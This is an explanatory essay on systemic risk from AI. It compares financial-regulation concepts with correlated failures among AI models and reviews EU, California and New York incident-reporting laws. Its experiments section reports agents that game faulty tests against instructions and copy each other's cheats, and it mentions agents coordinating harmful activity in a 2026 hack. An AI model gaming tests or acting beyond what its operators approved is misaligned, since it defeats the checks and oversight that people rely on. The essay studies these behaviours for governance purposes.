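# Governing systemic risk from AI: frameworks that look beyond single incidents

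## Systemic risk and single incidents

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than one of its parts. A bank can fail while other banks keep operating, and a hospital can lose its computers for a day while nearby hospitals take its emergency patients. But if most of a country's banks or hospitals stop working at once, nobody can take over their work. Economists and lawyers developed the idea for finance, and the European Union has since written it into its rules for large online platforms and for artificial intelligence (AI).

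Most law on AI safety is incident-based, meaning that its main duties begin with an identifiable harmful event or near miss, which somebody must report, investigate and correct. Such rules suit a case where a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, but they are less suited to the danger of many clinics depending on the same chatbot, which can exist before anything has gone wrong at any of them. Some harm also builds up through many small changes, with no single event to report.

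### What finance means by systemic risk

In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott (2003) use the term for the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system", and not just in one or two of its parts. The sign of such a breakdown, in their account in *What Is Systemic Risk*, is that most of the parts fail together.

People have used the term "systemic risk" in banking for three different mechanisms. A big shock, such as a collapse of the wider economy, can hit nearly every bank at once. A domino chain starts with one bank. Bank A defaults on what it owes Bank B, the loss is larger than B's capital (the cushion of its owners' money), so B defaults on Bank C, and so on. A common shock spreads indirectly. After one bank fails, lenders pull their money out of banks with similar investments before they know which of those banks are in trouble.

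In 1995, Kaufman described the domino version of systemic risk as an event that sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". Writers now often attribute this wording to Steven Schwarcz, a law professor who quoted it mainly to criticize it. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, compared it with two rival definitions and found that they agreed only on a trigger event followed by a chain of bad economic consequences. His own definition requires that a shock cause a chain of failures or large losses, and that the chain make capital scarcer or more expensive. It therefore excludes the collapse of a hedge fund that hurts only its wealthy investors.

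European Union law defines systemic risk more loosely than Schwarcz does. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) of the regulation defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The European Union amended the article in 2019 to also mention the economies of individual member states. Neither version requires a trigger or a chain of events, but both, like Schwarcz's definition, require damage outside the financial system, to people who depend on it.

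Researchers have long disagreed about which mechanism causes the damage in practice. Kaufman and Scott reviewed the American record and found that trouble at one bank spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures. They found little evidence that one bank's insolvency had ever caused healthy banks to fail. Schwarcz cites two accounts of bank failures in the Great Depression. Gary Richardson attributed between a third and a half of them to contagion and chains of illiquidity, while Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason argued that most of the banks failed for reasons of their own.

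The debate over these two mechanisms also applies to AI. In a correlated failure, many systems fail at once because they share a model, data, a supplier or a weakness. In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system spreads to other parts through their connections. If Kaufman and Scott interpret the record correctly, shared weaknesses deserve at least as much attention as cascades.

### Microprudential and macroprudential regulation

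In September 2000 Andrew Crockett, head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, told bank supervisors that microprudential regulation tries to keep individual institutions from failing, chiefly to protect their depositors, while macroprudential regulation tries to limit the economy's losses when significant portions of the financial system fail (Crockett, 2000, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*).

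Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, illustrated how the two kinds of regulator set rules by comparing a country's banks to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A microprudential regulator sets a requirement for each security based on its risk and accepts whatever total results. A macroprudential regulator first decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio would be tolerable, then works down to what each security contributes to it. This requires knowing which securities tend to fall together. Borio describes correlations across institutions as "important" to the macroprudential regulator and "irrelevant" to the microprudential one.

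Crockett made two objections to protecting the banking system by keeping every bank sound. The goal is too ambitious, because an occasional bank failure does little harm and a regulator who prevents every one weakens market discipline. It also achieves too little, because behaviour that makes sense for one bank can be ruinous when all banks adopt it. For example, a bank that lends more cautiously in a recession protects itself, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad.

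The 2008 financial crisis illustrates systemic risk. Banks in America and Europe held securities built on American mortgages, and many had borrowed heavily to buy them. When the losses came, banks sold assets to save themselves, which pushed prices down and forced other holders of the same assets to record losses and sell too. Supervisors had been checking banks one by one, and Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011) reported in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* that many observers blamed this largely "microprudential" framework. In the recitals to its 2010 regulation, the European Union acknowledged that supervision had failed to prevent "the accumulation of excessive risks within the financial system", and that responsibility was split among several authorities with no mechanism to turn warnings into action.

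Schwarcz argues for regulation on the grounds that firms are unlikely to reduce systemic risk by themselves. He compares the problem to an overgrazed common pasture, because a firm that takes less risk bears the whole cost of its restraint while most of the benefit goes to others.

*The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) challenges the conventional wisdom that financial regulators shifted their focus from individual firms to the whole system after 2008. It describes stress tests, capital buffers and liquidity requirements as "supposed macroprudential tools". An AI law could likewise have "systemic" in its title and still have regulators examine one company at a time.

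### A hundred hospitals

Suppose a hundred hospitals each use an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. At each hospital, the system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year.

If the hospitals' systems fail independently, the number of failures in a year follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* failures is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals out of a hundred, times 0.01 to the power *k*, times 0.99 to the power 100 − *k*. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives the chance of ten or more failures, which is about 0.00000008, or one in 13 million. If all the hospitals instead use the same model, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, that chance is 1%, and all hundred hospitals fail together. The table also includes a third arrangement, in which two unrelated models serve fifty hospitals each.

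| | Independent systems | One shared model | Two models, fifty hospitals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failure | 37% | 99% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | 1 in 13 million | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that all hundred fail in the same year | practically zero | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of ten years with no failure | 1 in 23,000 | 90% | 82% |

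The top row is the same throughout, so regulators cannot tell the arrangements apart by their average incident rate. The incident record is also misleading over any period they are likely to study. Ten years of independent systems would produce about ten reports, while ten years of the shared model would most likely produce none, making the country with the dangerous arrangement look safer.

A good supplier can widen the gap. If the shared model's yearly chance of failure is only 0.1%, expected failures drop by 90%, but a year with ten or more failures is still about 13,000 times more likely than with independent systems.

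Adding a second supplier doubles the chance of a large failure but makes a total failure a hundred times rarer. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether fifty working hospitals could treat the patients of all the hospitals.

Real cases would fall somewhere between these columns, since hospitals configure the same software differently and a model seldom fails everywhere at once. The example also contains no cascade. If each failed hospital sent its patients to a neighbouring one until that was overwhelmed too, even the independent systems would stop being safe. In either case, a regulator needs a map of which hospital uses which model and where each hospital's patients would go if it failed. Incident reports can help to draw this map if the form includes a field for the model's name.

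### From banks to AI models

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), who advise the ESRB, observe that current AI rules, both within firms and in the EU's AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, and so may not go far enough against systemic risk. They list common exposures as one of five sources of systemic risk in finance and warn that widespread use of similar models can create such exposures.

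Three scholars of law and ethics, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), have made the most developed attempt to restate the concept of systemic risk for AI in general. Their paper, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, draws four dimensions from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. It shows how each dimension works using hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence.

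Scale is the simplest dimension. Plausible falsehoods that reach people across the European Union have it, while a wrong birthday is a local error. The harm must also be collective, meaning that it can exceed the sum of the harm to individuals. For example, people who can no longer trust their sources lose the shared facts that courts and elections rely on. The third dimension is irreversibility. An editor can correct one falsehood, but the loss of trust is harder to repair. The last is complexity, meaning that parts interact and pass on failures in ways nobody can fully predict. This happens when other companies build products on a model and its errors turn up in all of them. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. Under this framework, that was a serious harm to him but not necessarily a systemic one, as long as such cases stay exceptional.

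Hacker and colleagues then separate four levels at which the risk can arise:

- A single model. Companies in hiring, lending and content moderation all rely on one leading language model, and its bias distorts decisions in every one of those fields.
- Several models. Financial firms use different models trained on similar data, the models react alike in a crisis, and the firms' trades amplify the swings in the market.
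- A model and a platform. Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale, in a place made for spreading images.
- A model and an institution. A police force uses software trained on past records to decide where to send officers, and old discrimination becomes fixed in the new patrols.

The levels are more useful than the dimensions, which are vaguer. A regulator can use the levels to decide where to look, and an inspector who tested models one at a time in a laboratory would miss three of the four. Hacker and colleagues apply the dimensions to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and AI's effect on the climate, and all three qualify. A test this broad may be detecting large harms in general, whether or not any system is at risk of breaking down. Irreversibility also fits poorly with the idea's origins in finance,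 since money withdrawn from a sound bank in a panic may return once lenders can tell which banks are sound. The EU AI Act takes a narrower approach and ties its own definition to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### Six questions for any framework

Together, finance, the hospital example and the four levels suggest questions to ask about a law or proposal presented as addressing systemic risk.

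1. *Which system does it protect?* "Breakdown" means little until somebody names the thing that might break. For the ESRB it is the financial system, and behind it the real economy. For AI it could be emergency care, payments or elections, and a rule that suits one of these may do nothing for another.

2. *Whom does it cover, and why them?* Every framework has a regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms a regulator has power over and those it has not. Many also use designation, an official decision that a firm, model or platform is important enough to the system to carry extra duties. The European Union took three criteria for importance from international guidance of 2009: size, interconnectedness with the rest of the system, and substitutability, meaning how far others could provide the same service after a failure. A small, cheap model on which a hundred hospitals depend would rank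 low on size and high on the other two. Legal labels are a poor guide. When the fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, the danger, according to Schwarcz, came from the sheer size of its exposure to other institutions, and had nothing to do with its being a hedge fund.

3. *Does anyone observe the whole?* Each of the hundred hospitals could know its own 1% exactly and have no idea that the other ninety-nine use the same model. Somebody has to collect the information across firms, and it helps if that somebody can do more than watch. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations. It cannot compel anyone to follow a recommendation, but those who receive one must act on it or explain why they have not.

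4. *Do duties apply before harm?* The regulation that set up the ESRB gives it the task of monitoring risk "in normal times". With the shared hospital model, a duty that waited for the first failure would wait a hundred years on average, and would then begin on the day when all hundred hospitals were down.

5. *Do requirements change as risk builds up?* Crockett pointed out that the usual indicators of financial risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, just when the danger is greatest. He wanted banks to build up their defences in good years and draw on them in bad ones. The counterpart for AI would be duties that grow as more hospitals adopt the same model, instead of a single check on the day of its release. Crockett admitted that the practical side was hard, beginning with which measurements should move the requirements up or down.

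6. *Can anyone contain a failure?* In a chain of bank failures, the dominoes stop at the first bank with enough capital to absorb the loss. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government's deposit insurer covered every creditor, so nobody learned what would have happened otherwise, but congressional staff worked it out. In the account that Kaufman and Scott give, a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the real figure, would have made twenty-seven of those banks insolvent. A loss of ten cents would have sunk none. The other banks had limited what they stood to lose and had watched their positions. A hospital's equivalent of capital might be a second model, or nurses who still know how to sort patients without one. Either has to be in place beforehand, because a fast failure leaves no time to arrange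 it.

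## Experiments on correlated and spreading AI failures

AI models that hospitals buy from different companies may still fail together, because the companies often train them on much the same text. How far AI needs a systemic approach depends on how much such failures overlap and whether they spread. Most of the evidence so far comes from exam questions and simulations.

### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It left out other questions because two good models agree on most questions simply by both being right. The data were the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time,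 compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised models' agreement in their errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

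*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a measure that subtracts chance agreement. Suppose two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time. We would expect both to be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

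Both studies have a problem because some questions are harder than others. If every model fails the hard questions and passes the easy ones, their errors will be correlated even if the models have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the Kim study, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

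A second experiment by Jo and colleagues casts doubt on this apparent refutation. The statistical model infers difficulty from which questions the models get wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard and the correlation disappears from the results. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which should be similar, they found almost no correlation. It emerged as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether question difficulty or a shared blind spot explained the results for the leaderboard with 14,042 questions.

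Difficulty can also be measured without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and treated disagreement among those people as a sign of difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for independent voters of the same quality. Difficulty explained 7% of that shortfall, or between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset, when Kohli sorted the items more finely. The models also shared a tendency to label pairs as contradictions when people did not, which accounted for half of the errors on the items that all nine got wrong. Human disagreement is an imperfect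 measure of difficulty, but this is fairly good evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the correlated errors.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

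AI models also make correlated errors outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

It hardly matters to people who depend on these systems whether the models fail together because of a shared flaw or because the case is hard, but the cause affects the remedy. Buying a different model will not help if the case is hard.

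### How much a second model helps

Buying a different model is the natural remedy for shared errors, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open models. They asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the answer is

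*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives a shared error rate of 9.8% at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. Halving each model's error rate would reduce shared errors much more, to 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

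The measured benefit was even smaller. When Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another kind they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A hospital that keeps a second company's model in reserve is much better protected against the first model going offline than against it being wrong.

Correlations between pairs of models can give a misleading picture of how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Chen also proved that two groups of models can have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations and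 still differ in how often every member fails, and likens the gap to a known weakness in models for pricing bundles of loans. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. The proof doesn't depend on these results, however, and it means that regulators who compare AI models only two at a time could misjudge systemic risk.

A more specific kind of diversity does seem to help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, as a sign of how much structure they shared. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks, with a modest average correlation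 of −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors might affect job applicants. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Random ranking understates how many applicants human recruiters would exclude, however, because competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants do not suit the job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes this kind of exclusion more likely. They conclude that several common objections to such "monoculture" fail and that the rest are not decisive against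 it in general.

### AI investors and runs

The damage from a run depends on what each participant expects the others to do. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which AI agents decide whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. Their working paper behind the bulletin, *Ex Machina*, gives the simulations' full rules.

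The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them are free to act. An investor who redeems gets 1 for certain. To pay it, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*,

where *θ* is a number up to 1 that describes the health of the fund's investments. Suppose *θ* is 0.6. If nobody redeems, staying pays 1.2. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, it pays 0.79. The break-even point is 20 redemptions, so an investor should stay only if they expect fewer than 20 others to leave. When *θ* is below 0.50, redeeming is always better, and above 0.77 staying is always better. In between, it makes sense to do whatever everyone else does.

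Anand and colleagues gave the game to two kinds of AI, Q-learning agents and language models. Q-learning agents learn by simple trial and error. Each agent keeps a score for each action in each situation, and after acting it moves that action's score a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. These agents trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1. Each read a description of the game and decided once, without practice.

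| | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the fund known, no default | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above it | All redeem below 0.50, all stay above 0.77, split in between |
| Health known, fund may default | Nearly all redeem, even above 0.77 | Almost the same as without default |
| Each investor sees a slightly different estimate of health, no default | Some redeem and some stay near the cut-off, with too many redemptions when estimates are noisy | Each redeems if its own estimate is below a common cut-off |

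The run occurs in the second row, where the fund pays its full return with probability *θ* and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff is unchanged, but every default lowers a Q-learning agent's score for staying by a tenth, while redeeming always pays 1. Once the score for staying falls below the score for redeeming, the agent rarely tries staying again, so it seldom gets to correct its mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

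The language models never started a run on a healthy fund. In the middle range, though, copies of the same model with the same instructions disagreed about what the others would do. Some reasoned that everyone would see that staying was best for all, while others expected the rest to redeem and did so themselves.

This complicates the idea that similar models are the main danger. A regulator who knew that all thirty investors used the same language model would have expected them to move together, but in the middle range they split. The Q-learning agents each learned their own scores and still ended up in the same run. They shared a learning method, so similarity mattered somewhat, but the method's reaction to losses caused the run. The third row also complicates the idea, because giving investors slightly different information made the language models' reasoning more similar but kept the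 Q-learning agents from all taking the same action.

The experiment used one language model, tested each setting three times and did not let the model see others leave. Real investors in a run see prices fall and read the news, and a language model given the same information might well leave when others do.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see one another's work. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of all 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to get round the tests and to report a problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

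Agents working alone did this 7% of the time. Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, and in many of the experiments planted a cheat in it and changed one detail at a time. With no cheat in the file, 44% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. With one cheat marked "accepted", 96% did. For the older gpt-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. The newer model's starting rate was high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, 30 of 68 single agents that were shown that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not shown the sentence.

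In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it. An incident-based regime would count those rejections as successes even though the behaviour spread. Restarting with a fresh agent worked better than rejecting cheats. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% among agents who had not seen an accepted cheat.

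Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

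Spread from the planted cheater does not explain all these figures. The cheater had six neighbours, but 11% of the other agents is about twenty per network, so most of the cheating in that first round must have had another source. A likely source is seeing honest teammates fail. In Vaid's follow-up experiment, agents who saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14% of the time, while none of those with an empty file cheated. Nobody cheated on the second problem, which a third of the network agents received. The experiments with planted files are better evidence of cause and effect than the networks, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in those experiments.

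The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every agent in the networks ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the experiment does not show how far cheating would spread if some of the neighbours used a model that did not copy it. Mixing models might slow the spread considerably, which would be a stronger argument for model diversity than any in the work on shared wrong answers.

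### Failures outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measured harm to anyone. If 67 models fail the same mathematics problem, no one is harmed unless people rely on the answer, and even then someone may catch the mistake or it may do little harm. Laboratory agents also work under rules that an experimenter chose, often with the first misdeed already in place. There are signs that deployed agents can go wrong together. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. That does not establish that they copied one another as Vaid's agents did.

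Field evidence on shared errors is thin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined programming competitions that show entrants their scores on public data but rank them on hidden data. Scores fell further on the hidden data where entries were more alike, which would fit entrants making the same errors, but this is only a correlation. The study also found that AI assistants made code look more uniform while the underlying approaches remained varied.

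The evidence on shared suppliers is much stronger. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a timing fault disrupted the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. The outage lasted 15 hours and reached more than 60 countries, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which cites an estimate by the firm Parametrix that American companies lost $500–650 million. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) places the disruption in a single AWS region, US-EAST-1. DW reported problems with services including Amazon's own shopping site, Prime Video and Alexa.

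The AWS outage was a cascade, so the services it stopped did not have to be similar. A shop and a voice assistant can run completely different software and still stop together because both need the same database. The failure was in ordinary cloud software, which AI services depend on as much as other services do. The outage was widespread, but AWS restored service within a day, so it fell well short of the lasting breakdown that worries financial regulators.

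*AIDA* (2026), a registry of disruptions at 30 providers of AI models, coding tools and the infrastructure they run on, lists 2,977 confirmed incidents between January 2025 and October 2026, or more than four a day. The total does not measure how many customers each incident affected. It also comes largely from providers' own status pages, which would not normally list a model that stays online but gives thousands of people the same wrong answer.

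## Laws built on reporting incidents

Most of the disruptions in the AIDA registry are public because companies chose to post them on their own status pages. Incident-based laws require companies to disclose the most serious cases. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

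### From a death to a correction

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed reporting procedure. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software that triages emergency patients. Suppose such a system at one of the hundred hospitals classifies a man's heart attack as minor, and he dies in the waiting room.

The EU AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can qualify even if a person could have overruled the software. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes the example of a doctor who misses a condition because an AI system classed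 the patient as low risk.

The provider, the company that put the software on the market, must report as soon as it suspects that the software contributed to the death, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. In some cases the ten days start when the hospital learns of it. The limit is two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure and for infringements that harm people in several countries, and fifteen days for everything else. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

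The report goes to the national authority that polices unsafe products in the country where the man died. Amendments of July 2026 (marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) changed this for companies that made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. Most of their reports now go to the AI Office, part of the Commission.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder later investigation of the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take measures, which can include a recall. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it took no action. A lesson from one hospital could reach the other ninety-nine this way, although Article 73 does not itself require anyone to warn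 them.

Almost none of this operates yet. Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

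### Reports on the most capable models

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

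Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the form as a way to show compliance with Article 55.

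Providers that sign the Code must also pay attention to near misses, which the Act does not mention. A near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

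- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

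New York's RAISE Act was originally a different kind of law from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights one large remaining difference: developers will have 72 hours to report incidents in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

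| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
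| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In December 2026 | Mostly waiting for the high-risk rules | In force | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |

The figure for high-risk systems comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins, and California's deadlines from Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

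### What "a single incident" leaves out

Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

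An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 victims, but according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later halved the number of victims, which widened the definition, and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which narrowed it. A "course of conduct" could have included harm that a model caused in many places over many months.

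If a triage model caused one death at each of sixty hospitals over a year, the total would exceed SB 53's threshold, but the sixty separate mistakes would be hard to describe as a single incident. Even if all sixty patients died on the same night after a faulty update, the law would probably not apply, because ranking patients badly is not one of the three kinds of behaviour it lists. The definition suits a model that helps somebody make a weapon, but it is a poor fit for most of the correlated failures and gradual harm that concern people who study systemic risk.

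### Duties that apply before harm

None of these laws relies on incident reports alone, and SB 53 is arguably more a transparency law than a reporting law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their independent assessments, internal governance, security for unreleased models and incident response plans. They must also review the framework every year and publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new model, according to Brookings. New York will require the largest developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The threshold for a large developer is $500 million in revenue, National Law Review reports.

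These duties can lead to disputes even when no incident has occurred. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke SB 53 on the day it released the models, whether or not they ever harm anyone.

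The EU requires more from providers of the most capable models before any harm occurs, including that they assess and reduce systemic risks. For high-risk systems, Article 72 will require providers to monitor performance for as long as a system is in use. Where relevant, they will also have to analyze how it interacts with other AI systems, which is one of the few duties in these laws that extend beyond a single product.

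California's early duties have the same gap as its reporting duty because they use the same definition. A developer could write an excellent safety framework without considering how many hospitals depend on its model.

### The case for incident reporting

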